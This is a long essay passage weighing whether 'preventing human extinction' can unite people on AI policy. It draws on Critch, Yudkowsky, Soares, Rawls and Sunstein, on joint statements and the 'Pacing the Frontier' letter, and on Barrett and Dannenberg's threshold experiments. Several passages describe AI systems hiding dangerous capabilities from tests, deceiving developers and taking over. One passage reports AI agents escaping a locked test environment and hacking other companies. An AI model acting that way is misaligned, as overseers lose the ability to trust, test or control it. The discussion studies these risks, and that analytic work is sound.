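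Aiming only at survival changes which research looks urgent. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch expects companies to put plenty of work into making one system obey one customer, because nobody will buy a system that doesn't. He expects them to neglect failures that are nobody's job to prevent. He compares these failures to a patient getting a huge medical bill because the doctor, the office and the insurer each assumed that somebody else had checked the insurance coverage. He thinks solving obedience could even leave less time for the harder problem of preventing such failures, since companies can release very powerful systems only once the systems do what customers want.

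Aiming only at survival makes part of the technical problem clearer. Releasing an obedient AI system to everyone would count as a success if obedience were the only goal, but researchers aiming at survival would still have to ask what happens once everyone has one.

### How concrete is human extinction?

Whether any humans are left is a clear question today, but it might not be once the technologies this goal concerns exist.

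Suppose an AI system scans everyone's brain, runs the copies on computers and disposes of the bodies. The system has met the standard of human survival only if the copies are human. Otherwise, it has killed eight billion people. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has explained that when he says he expects AI to kill everyone, he doesn't rule out that it might store people's brains as data and run them later. He thinks most people would call that death anyway.

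Critch and Krueger set aside the question of what counts as human. That seems right for somebody designing an off switch, but somebody who had to write the word "human" into a system's instructions would need to answer it.

Voluntary extinction, which their standard doesn't count, is harder to exclude. AI companions might be so charming that fewer people have children in each generation, until nobody does. The Earth would stay habitable, and nobody would have forced anyone. But great social skill is one of the abilities that could make a system prepotent, and a system with that skill might talk people into choices they would otherwise have hated. Whether the extinction was voluntary would then depend on where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and people disagree about that even in advertising.

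A bigger difficulty is that researchers can't run repeated trials to measure how often humanity would die out. Critch compares keeping humanity alive to keeping a car on the road, since both require staying within certain limits, but engineers can crash many test cars. Researchers could monitor the oxygen in the air and the temperature of the oceans, but by the time these showed a problem, a prepotent system would already be out of control.

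So researchers need stand-in measures that give an earlier warning. They might test whether people can shut a system down, whether people understand what it will do, or whether it hides its capabilities. Critch and Krueger also worry that people who rely on AI for everything will become too weak to manage dangerous technology, and they suggest watching for declines in attention span, literacy, numeracy and social skills. They want these measures to be "collectively agreeable", which is a demanding requirement.

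Researchers who all want humanity to survive can still disagree about whether people must always be able to shut an AI system down. One might insist on it, while another might accept a guardian that nobody can switch off, as long as it keeps everyone safe. Critch strongly opposes building such a guardian, but he says he knows lots of people who think it would be the best thing for humanity. If there is a switch, somebody also has to control it. Giving it to one government might protect us from the system, but that government would then control the most powerful technology on Earth.

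Measures of people's economic role raise similar problems. If machines did all the work and everyone lived comfortably on the proceeds, some people would see this as the loss of humanity's last bargaining power and others as the end of drudgery.

People who all want to survive can also disagree about how much risk is too much. Critch remarks that some people would accept a 1% chance of dying to double their lifespan, while others are happy to live to 80 and find the 1% frightening. The two groups would probably disagree in the same way about an AI system that might cure most diseases and had a 1% chance of killing everyone.

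Even an agreed measure can fail. Critch and Krueger warn that developers may end up selecting systems that hide their dangerous abilities, because those systems look safe enough to release. A reassuring test result could mean that a system lacks dangerous abilities or that it is hiding them. Survival is a concrete outcome, but researchers can't test for it without making judgements about power and risk, and people who all want to survive will disagree about those judgements.

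### Is the lower standard easier to meet?

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed a very low standard for alignment. He said he would accept a powerful AI that could carry out one crucial feat of engineering if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The AI wouldn't have to share human values exactly or resolve moral dilemmas correctly. If anyone survived, he said, the developers would have solved alignment.

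Those are two standards. A system that killed seven billion people could still leave survivors, but it would have killed far more than a billion. Yudkowsky doesn't care much about the difference, because he thinks nearly all the difficulty is in making everyone's death less than nearly certain.

Soares agrees, and he compares the problem to building a circuit that gives the right answer only some of the time. If somebody can make it right 51% of the time, doing much better probably isn't hard. The comparison is odd, though, because one way to improve such a circuit is to run it many times and take the most common answer, and nobody can do that with a machine that might kill everyone.

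Even the modest goal of survival is difficult, according to Yudkowsky, because it takes more than a harmless AI. A sponge won't kill anyone, and neither will a very weak AI, but neither would stop another company from building a deadly system six months later. He therefore wants a system that can carry out a "pivotal act", something big enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is using tiny self-copying machines to destroy every graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that developers use to train AI. He offers this as a rough guide to the power needed and says he isn't recommending it.

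A system that could do this could also kill everyone. Engineers usually learn from failures, but this system's developers couldn't learn from a serious one because nobody would survive it. They therefore can't train the system by letting it attempt dangerous things and correcting its mistakes. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Some problems, such as the system deliberately deceiving its developers, may not appear until it is capable enough to get away with it.

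The low standard therefore removes the moral philosophy but leaves most of the engineering. Developers would still need to give a very powerful system a goal they chose and be confident that it will keep to it. Soares says researchers are still trying to find out how to point such a system at any goal at all. If they could reliably point it at a huge task that leaves people alive, they could probably point it at something more ambitious. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares think "don't kill everyone" already requires solving most of alignment.

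Moral questions also arise after the pivotal act, when a small group of developers would have enormous power over the future. Soares has urged them to end the immediate danger and then hand the big decisions to some process that lets people's moral views keep developing, rather than leave their own fingerprints on the future. He asks readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had been able to fix their own morality in place forever. One critic replied that no such process is neutral, because there are many ways to work out what people would come to value, they give different results, and choosing one requires value judgments. Some processes may still be better than others, but somebody's values would shape the future whichever one the developers picked.

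Critch dislikes the whole plan of making the first powerful AI so strong that it prevents all others. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he grants that the plan is logically valid, but he argues that telling people you intend to take over the world and then save it is likely to alienate anyone who might have helped. He wouldn't worry if ten laboratories were all looking for rules to keep the world's AI systems from collectively destroying humanity, but if all ten were looking for a safe way to take over the world, he would worry that one of them would wrongly think it had succeeded.

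So two people who both put survival first can want nearly opposite things. A machine that could destroy every GPU on Earth against everyone's wishes would probably be prepotent, and Critch thinks nobody should ever build one.

Other researchers doubt that a pivotal act is necessary. If governments and large companies keep a big lead in computing power, they might be able to use their own AI to help contain a dangerous system after somebody builds it. Safety would then come from many layers of protection, and no single system would have to be trustworthy enough to hold the fate of the world. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* is consistent with this view. It describes alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" rather than love for humanity, and ranks detection above prevention. On this view, the lower standard could be much easier to meet. The main disagreement is over whether people would get the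 chance to correct a serious mistake.

### What if an AI cared about us only slightly?

Soares thinks that an AI indifferent to people would probably kill them. He argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a dangerous rival. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take humanity apart for materials than to protect everything against whatever we built next. Soares answers the objection that we don't kill all the cows by pointing out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and that we keep cows partly because we don't yet know how to turn their parts into something more useful.

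Paul Christiano disputes this in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?* because sparing people would take so few resources. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could make humanity almost harmless with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Even a tiny preference for or against human survival would then matter more than the few resources saved by killing us.

Christiano thinks it is quite plausible that AI systems would have a tiny preference in our favour. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we know of, and they care at least a little about weaker creatures. He guesses that people would spend more than a millionth of their resources on what those creatures want, although evolution was not directed at making us kind. AI systems also learn by imitating people, and developers reward them for treating people well. He is impressed by the counterargument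 that people evolved kindness before they were very clever, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable, which could eventually remove kindness if it got in the way. He still thinks an AI takeover would have about an even chance of killing billions.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply at greater length in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would pick up a preference for human freedom just because the idea appears in its training data. Even if it did, and spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might edit people to suit its own tastes, as even a conservationist might want to edit the cruellest parasites. It might hold us to the morality of the 2020s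 for thousands of years, or decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms. Or it might turn our brains into software and leave us alone, so that the first copies to master their new environment became dictators until the stars went out.

These are good reasons to doubt that a slight concern for people would give us a wonderful future, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would keep us alive. The edited people and the people stuck with the morality of the 2020s both survive. The wish-granting machine clearly leads to extinction, and the nematode paradise might. Whether the software dictatorship counts as survival depends on whether digital copies are human. If survival is the only standard, Yudkowsky and Soares need their other claim, that an AI probably wouldn't care about us at all.

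Neither side has much evidence. Christiano is generalising from one species, and an AI system that treats people well while they can still switch it off may not do so later. His argument is a good reason not to be nearly certain of extinction, but it would be reckless to build a superintelligence relying on it. It also shows how low the survival standard is. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that confining humanity to a billionth of the universe would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if everyone there were happy.

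### "Aligned to whom?"

If developers could choose an AI's values, people would want to know whose values they would choose. In *Aligned to whom?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the question is moot for now, because nobody knows how to give an AI any particular goals. They compare superintelligence to a suicide button, which people can agree to ban without agreeing on who should own it.

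They advise world leaders to ask whether anyone should be rushing to build superintelligence, and to postpone the question of what humanity should do with a safe one. They argue that discussing its uses now makes it look like a prize and encourages countries to race for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares do have an answer for later, which they call coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be, and look for where those wishes agree. They would include all living humans, mainly because that is the obvious compromise. But they don't want a ban to depend on anyone accepting this idea, and they say nothing else "should be packaged with the survival of humanity".

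They use survival as a reason not to build something, which avoids many of the problems of measurement. A government may be able to find out whether a company is training an enormous AI model, even if nobody can say whether humanity would survive the result.

But the question of whose values to use is moot only if developers can't steer these systems. If they gain partial control, so that powerful AI systems usually do what their owners want, it matters who the owners are, and Critch's problem of many obedient systems also arises. A ban would also have to end eventually unless humanity gave up on superintelligence for good, and whoever decided when to end it would still need a standard for a safe system.

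## Can people cooperate on a goal without agreeing on the reasons or the plan?

Yudkowsky and Soares want world leaders to agree on a ban before they agree on anything else about AI. This may be less optimistic than it sounds, because people who disagree about religion, morality and politics manage to live under the same laws. There are two well-known theories of how they do this.

### Overlapping consensus

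In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) argues that a democracy can hold together even if its citizens never agree about God or the purpose of life, because they can all support the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. In his example, one citizen belongs to a religion that teaches toleration. Another follows Kant or Mill and values freedom as part of a whole theory of how to live. A third has no such theory but thinks that political values such as liberty normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. All three support freedom of worship without having to adopt one another's views.

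Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only while neither side can do better by breaking it. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that rulers had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, it was because neither was strong enough to suppress the other. A consensus is real if each group would keep supporting the principle after becoming dominant.

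An agreement about AI could easily fail this test. A company might support slowing down while it is behind and lose interest once it is ahead. Rawls also discusses Thomas Hobbes, who appealed to the fear of death because he thought a society divided by religious conflict shared little else. The call to prevent extinction is a similar appeal, and Rawls thinks agreements based only on self-interest are fragile.

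But Protestants who won a religious war would be safe, while a company that won the race to build a deadly AI system would die with everyone else. Fear could hold an agreement to prevent extinction together even when one side pulls ahead, as long as the leader thinks its own system might be the deadly one. A leader who fears only its rivals' systems has a reason to speed up. Many people also oppose extinction because they think killing everyone is wrong, and that reason still applies when they gain power.

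Rawls adds that people must also agree on how to assess evidence, because otherwise they can't tell whether anyone is following the principles. He calls an agreement without this "worthless". Two governments, for example, could both promise never to build an AI system that threatens humanity, then disagree about whether a particular system does.

### Incompletely theorized agreement

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argues that judges must decide many cases quickly alongside colleagues with different moral views, so they look for a result they can all accept and a modest reason for it. He calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. Some people may want to protect endangered species because they think we owe something to nature, others because ecosystems depend on those species or because an obscure plant might contain a medicine. They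 can pass the law without settling which reason is right.

Sunstein also quotes Stephen Breyer on the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Breyer said its members relied on past practice because they couldn't have worked out a rational scale of punishments. If you ask your friends to rank every crime by how much punishment it deserves, he said, their lists won't match.

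People can also accept a general principle but dispute what follows from it. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. Legislators who can't agree on how clean a factory must be may pass a law requiring "a margin of safety" and leave officials to decide how large it should be. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) credits such agreements with making constitutions and large regulatory agencies possible, but he is more interested in agreements on particular results. He says that people in legal disputes who get stuck on an abstraction move to something more specific, while Rawls is more interested in how people who disagree on particulars can agree on something abstract.

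A vague law can still work if a court or an agency has the authority to say what it means. No institution has that authority over the phrase "the risk of extinction from AI", so people who agree on those words still have to negotiate what to do about the risk.

### Agreements on AI policy

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed applying Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements to AI. They worried that people concerned with present harms and people concerned with much more advanced AI would compete for policymakers' attention, and that policymakers might then treat both as interest groups. They think such an agreement makes sense when the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon and a practical problem can't wait.

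Stix and Maas give disinformation as one example. One person might worry about fake videos in the next election, and another that a misinformed society will handle more powerful AI badly, but both could support the same rules. Stix and Maas also suggest rules on military AI, norms for publishing research that others could misuse, and limits on technology that lets authorities shape what people think. Some people would support those limits to protect privacy today, and others to prevent lock-in, an event after which values or power arrangements stay fixed for a very long time. People can support any of these measures without thinking that human extinction is likely.

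Stix and Maas compare three earlier technologies:

- **Recombinant DNA.** In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms feared that they might create new infectious diseases. They met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and set shared standards. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, so participants could agree on laboratory precautions without deciding whether people should redesign life.
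- **Missile defence.** Early attempts to put atomic weapons under international control, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of natural and social scientists took on a smaller target, systems for shooting down ballistic missiles, which they thought would encourage both sides to build more missiles. They kept a high level of agreement on concrete policies, got to know officials and talked to Soviet scientists. Stix and Maas credit them with preparing the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.
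- **Nanotechnology.** In 2003, Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley argued in public about whether tiny machines could assemble things molecule by molecule. The press turned the field into a fight between two camps. Stix and Maas think its members missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly.

These cases are suggestive, but three hand-picked examples can't show that unity causes success. The biologists at Asilomar ran the laboratories they were regulating, whereas many AI researchers work for competing companies. We also don't know what policy a more united nanotechnology community would have won. The missile case is the most useful because the broad goal of controlling nuclear technology failed and a narrow measure succeeded. Even that success was temporary, because the United States left the treaty in 2002, when Russia was far weaker than the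 Soviet Union had been.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement may break down unexpectedly as AI changes, because nobody has worked out where the common ground ends. It may also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. They worry most about a vague agreement, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which hides people's differences and doesn't commit anyone to do anything. They would prefer a certification scheme that names the tests a product has to pass.

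### Which kind of agreement is "prevent extinction"?

"Prevent human extinction" is much closer to a general principle like "murder is wrong" than to a specific rule like a speed limit, so its supporters can still disagree about almost any proposal for achieving it.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, show how far apart the actions can be. They work at MIRI, as Soares does, and they consider four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

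1. Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, then use them.
2. The US government races to build advanced AI first and takes control of its development worldwide.
3. Companies carry on much as they do now, with light regulation.
4. Countries slow one another down by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

Barnett and Scher think only a halt to dangerous AI development avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They rate a US national project as high risk for loss of control, war and harmful lock-in. A supporter of that project could reply that letting a reckless rival build advanced AI first would be even more dangerous. Both sides want to prevent extinction, but they disagree about whether to halt AI development or speed it up.

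The goal of preventing extinction rules out deliberately replacing humanity, and it lets someone object to a plan by showing that the plan might kill everyone, but it doesn't settle how a legislator should vote. Stating the goal publicly can still get a neglected subject onto the agenda, which may be all that a public statement needs to do.

People can support the same specific measure for different reasons. A rule requiring developers to pass certain tests before they train a very large model could attract people who fear extinction, people who fear terrorism, and people who fear that a foreign government will steal the model. Barnett and Scher argue in this way for an "off switch", their term for the technical and legal ability to halt AI development on demand. They think people who doubt that AI will escape human control should still want one, because it would help against terrorists and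 unstable geopolitics. Researchers have also agreed on lists of technical work without sharing a view of the future, as in the Singapore Consensus of 2025.

### Four joint statements and what came after them

The oldest of these statements concerns nuclear weapons. In July 1955, Bertrand Russell released a manifesto signed by eleven people, including Albert Einstein. Nearly all were scientists, and nine had Nobel Prizes. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, urged governments to settle disputes peacefully, and advised readers to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest." Russell wanted signatories with different politics, so the text didn't blame either side in the Cold War.

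Even in a text this short, two signatories added reservations. The manifesto called on people to renounce war. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist, wanted to add "as a means of settling differences between States", which would not have ruled out revolutions. The American geneticist Hermann Muller accepted giving up nuclear weapons only if countries also made balanced reductions in all their other arms.

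The signatories then took different approaches. Russell became president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which wanted Britain to give up its bomb whatever other countries did, and he later went to prison for civil disobedience. The physicist Joseph Rotblat spent decades organising the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met privately. Linus Pauling collected thousands of scientists' signatures against nuclear testing. Their efforts interfered little with one another, and the manifesto led directly to Pugwash, which became one of the channels for the discussions on missile defence. A general statement can help when it brings together people who then work on something specific.

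The *Statement on AI Risk* of 2023 was even shorter, and it united people who soon took opposite sides on a California bill. SB 1047, which the legislature passed the next year and the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists to sign the statement, supported the bill. OpenAI, whose chief executive Sam Altman had also signed, opposed it and said the federal government should deal with such risks. Anthropic, led by another signatory, Dario Amodei, asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

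This doesn't prove that anyone signed insincerely, since a person can think extinction is a global priority and still believe that a particular state law is a bad way to prevent it. But the statement gave its signatories no way to tell a reasonable objection from an excuse, because they hadn't agreed on any measure, or even on what a good one would have to achieve. Separately, some AI ethics researchers criticised the statement for directing attention away from present harms.

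The *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, along with strong public support. More than 800 people had signed when it came out, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The number later passed 50,000. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both the left and the right. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

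The organisers listed mass unemployment and the loss of freedom, dignity and control among their reasons, alongside extinction. As Sunstein's theory would suggest, people with very different worries could support the same action. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed.

Even "prohibition" was open to interpretation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it wasn't a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Someone else could sign hoping for a treaty that stops development for decades. The signatories didn't say who would enforce the prohibition, how anyone would recognise superintelligence before building it, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Signing therefore didn't commit anyone to a particular bill or treaty.

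### "Pacing the Frontier"

In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems do themselves. They warned that AI might advance faster than people could understand or control it, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives.

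The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed the letter on the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. The letter therefore had impressive support from leaders, but it isn't evidence of what most employees thought.

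The wording left out extinction. It also deliberately left out any call to slow down now, because a person could support building a way to slow down without agreeing on when to use it. The signatories' public comments show how much disagreement this allowed. The table paraphrases some of the 70 comments in a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication.

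| Signatory | View |
|---|---|
| Micah Carroll, OpenAI | The world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban |
| Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic | The current pace isn't dangerous yet, but it could become so |
| Danny Sawyer, Google | Pacing could do more harm than good, so any attempt should be well planned |
| Dylan Moore, OpenAI | The US should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance |
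| Michael Thiessen, Google | The US should work with China, which has shown interest in cooperating |
| Francesca Surraco, Anthropic | Governments need to impose binding rules now |
| Joshua Achiam, OpenAI | It is unclear what form the tools should take, and they shouldn't be excessive |
| Luke Drago, Thinking Machines | Many plans for a pause would concentrate power in too few hands |

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concludes that the letter's signatories don't agree with each other. They do disagree about what to do next, but they agreed on one fairly concrete request. The letter is closer than the 2023 statement to Sunstein's agreements on particular results. It falls short of his standard because "tools" could mean anything from a method for counting computer chips to a treaty with inspectors.

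Soares criticised the letter for this kind of ambiguity. He pointed to its phrase "address emerging risks", which an ordinary reader might take to mean fixing today's misbehaving models, but he suspected that many signatories were thinking of machines that would eventually cover the continents with factories and crush humanity. He said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, somebody would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by describing how the bridge helps commuters.

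thezvi agrees that the authors made the phrase as ambiguous as they could, but thinks they were right to. Stronger wording would have cost them signatures, and the request was worth making on anyone's view of the danger. This seems right for a first step. The cost comes later, when officials ask what the tools are for and the signatories give them different answers.

### The dispute over Amodei's proposals

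In late 2026, people who shared a fear of AI argued over what rules to write. That June, Amodei had explained that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly asked for modest measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls because nothing stronger seemed possible. He thought the evidence of danger had since become undeniable. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates research and development.

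By mid-July, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published plans too. All three had signed the 2023 statement, and they now agreed on independent testing and a body led by the United States, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). But they disagreed about who should have the power to block a release, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their answers to three existing institutions. Amodei wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency that could block releases from its first day. Hassabis preferred a body like the one American stockbrokers fund to regulate themselves, with voluntary reviews that might become compulsory. Altman's model was the International Atomic Energy Agency.

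They also disagreed about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting them in late July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that Anthropic's name was missing. Anthropic said it had never advocated banning such models, but stressed that people could misuse powerful ones for cyberattacks or biological attacks. The disagreement matters directly for pacing because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. *Pacing the Frontier* came out a few days after the letter, with signatories from companies on both sides.

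In early September, the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state AI safety laws asked AI companies in a letter to work together, saying that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Later that month, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reported mixed reactions from policymakers around the world. ABC News (2026), in the headline of *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, added that acting on the agreement would be harder.

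In November, Amodei proposed detailed legislation. The government could block risky training, outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping rules for its own benefit.

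Amodei had answered a similar charge in August. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him saying that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that would slow down the leading companies, including Anthropic. Whether he is right depends on the details of the rules, and wanting humanity to survive doesn't help anyone judge them. Sacks could want to prevent extinction as much as Amodei does and still think the plan would mostly protect large companies from competition.

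Still, these rivals had moved a long way in three years, from one sentence about extinction to overlapping plans for testing. It is hard to say how much the sentence contributed, because events also pushed them toward cooperation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists two such events. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

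### Experiments on averting a shared loss

Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in the US, China and the various companies all see that the others want to slow down too. That is true if each of them would rather slow down as long as everyone else does, but not if each would rather keep going while the others slow down. Experiments by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg show how easily a group can move from one situation to the other.

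They designed the experiments, published in 2012, to study climate negotiations. Students played in groups of ten. Each player had twenty chips to keep or contribute. Ten cost 10 cents each to contribute, and the other ten cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before choosing, the players could propose a target for the group and pledge an amount, but the pledges weren't binding.

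When everyone knows the threshold, an equal share is 15 chips, which costs €6 (ten cheap chips for €1 in total and five expensive ones for €5). If the other nine players contribute their shares, the last player does better to pay €6 than to lose €15. But if the others contribute nothing, one player can't reach the threshold alone and would waste the money. The players therefore mainly need to trust each other, and pledges help them do so. Most groups reached the target.

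In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200 chips, and the players learned it only after contributing. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. One percent of €15 is 15 cents, so with the 5-cent payment, contributing an expensive chip returned 20 cents to its owner and €2 to the group as a whole, but it cost the owner €1. The group did best if everyone contributed everything, but each player did better by keeping the expensive chips.

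In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain how much they had to contribute to prevent disaster. Players still proposed ambitious targets, but they pledged less than they proposed and contributed less than they pledged, so disaster was almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did little harm when the threshold was known. Barrett and Dannenberg think the collapse helps explain why countries agree on the goal of avoiding dangerous climate change and then act as if there were no danger.

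In 2014 they published a follow-up that varied how uncertain the threshold was. Groups often avoided the loss when the uncertainty was small, but almost never when it was large. Behaviour changed sharply at the point where a chip becomes worth less to the giver than it costs. With a range only ten chips wide, for example, each chip lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the giver, more than the €1 it costs.

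The result about the size of the loss suggests that people may not need to settle whether an AI disaster would kill everyone or only most people before they cooperate to prevent it, as long as they all think it would be much worse than the cost of prevention. The result about the threshold is discouraging for AI. The students knew that a threshold existed, but nobody knows which AI system would be the first that people couldn't control, and experts don't even agree that there will be one.

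The experiments leave out other features of AI development, so the collapse in the laboratory shouldn't be read as a forecast. Some of these features make cooperation harder. Players who kept all their chips saved only €11, whereas a company that wins the AI race might make a fortune and a country might gain a military advantage. A generous player could also make up for a selfish one, but if a single uncontrollable system is enough to kill everyone, nine cautious developers can't make up for a reckless tenth. Other features make cooperation easier. Only a few companies and countries can build the most advanced systems, and they can watch each other for years, change course and sign agreements with penalties, none of which the students could do.

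The results do suggest that negotiators should look for a clear line, such as a limit on the computing power used for training or a test that a model must pass. Dawn Song, a computer scientist and Meta executive who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, warned against "arbitrary thresholds that fail to capture true risk". She has a point, since the real danger may not start where negotiators draw the line. But a treaty can still attach a known penalty to crossing it. If inspectors can detect a violation and other countries will respond by cutting off chip supplies, a government has a definite reason to comply, even if it doubts that the next system would kill anyone.

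## Does the goal bring researchers together or keep some out?

A goal can put people off before anyone asks them to sign a joint statement, and those people are much harder to count than the signatories. The available evidence covers what researchers study, what they worry about and whom they work with.

### What safety researchers study

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make three objections to equating AI safety with preventing existential risk. Equating the two may exclude people who are committed to safety but approach it differently, such as an engineer who works on keeping a classifier accurate when its data are noisy. It could also lead the public to think AI safety is only about extreme scenarios. And people who doubt those scenarios might resist safety measures of every kind. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh warns that what sounds like science fiction may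 put off practical lawmakers.

Experiments on the public are relevant to the second objection, but the first is about researchers. The review of 383 papers tests the claim that AI safety research is mainly about existential risk, so it doesn't directly test the first objection.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started with 2,783 papers and dropped those that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use. Most of the remaining papers were practical engineering. In the largest group by method, researchers designed and tested algorithms, for instance to classify images correctly when some training labels are wrong, or to make a model forget data it had learned. In another large group, they trained simulated agents to explore safely. About a tenth of the papers presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without tests.

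The review's search ended on 1 November 2023 and missed most preprints, where a lot of safety research first appears. Sorting papers by topic can also hide why people wrote them. The citation search started from eleven papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Critch gives as an example of an agenda that avoids the subject of extinction. The review would classify a paper on giving robots the right goals the same way whether or not its author feared extinction. So we can't tell from the review how many safety researchers are worried about extinction.

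A follow-up, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), fills some of the gaps by adding 1,397 safety papers from 35 laboratories and various individuals, up to July 2025. It compares the enlarged collection with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. The ethics papers were mostly about discrimination and fairness, and often involved the people affected, which the safety papers almost never did. But both fields study unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. Ethics researchers want explanations so that they can hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want them in order to prevent the failure.

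Safety papers have also become more like ethics papers over the years. If the extinction goal were driving the fields apart, one might expect their papers to have become less alike, since extinction became a much more prominent subject in 2023. This is weak evidence, though. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound the same, and people can study similar problems without wanting to work together.

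### What worries AI researchers most

Most AI researchers don't specialise in safety or ethics, and a shared goal would be more useful if they accepted it too. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey emailed in summer 2024 to 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers to an online archive. It analyses 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited, from 92 countries. About three-quarters came from people at universities and research organisations. The paper gives a higher response rate, 7.6%, because it counts everyone who started the survey.

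One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, giving each up to three topics. The table shows the four most common topics, along with bias and the topics closest to extinction.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
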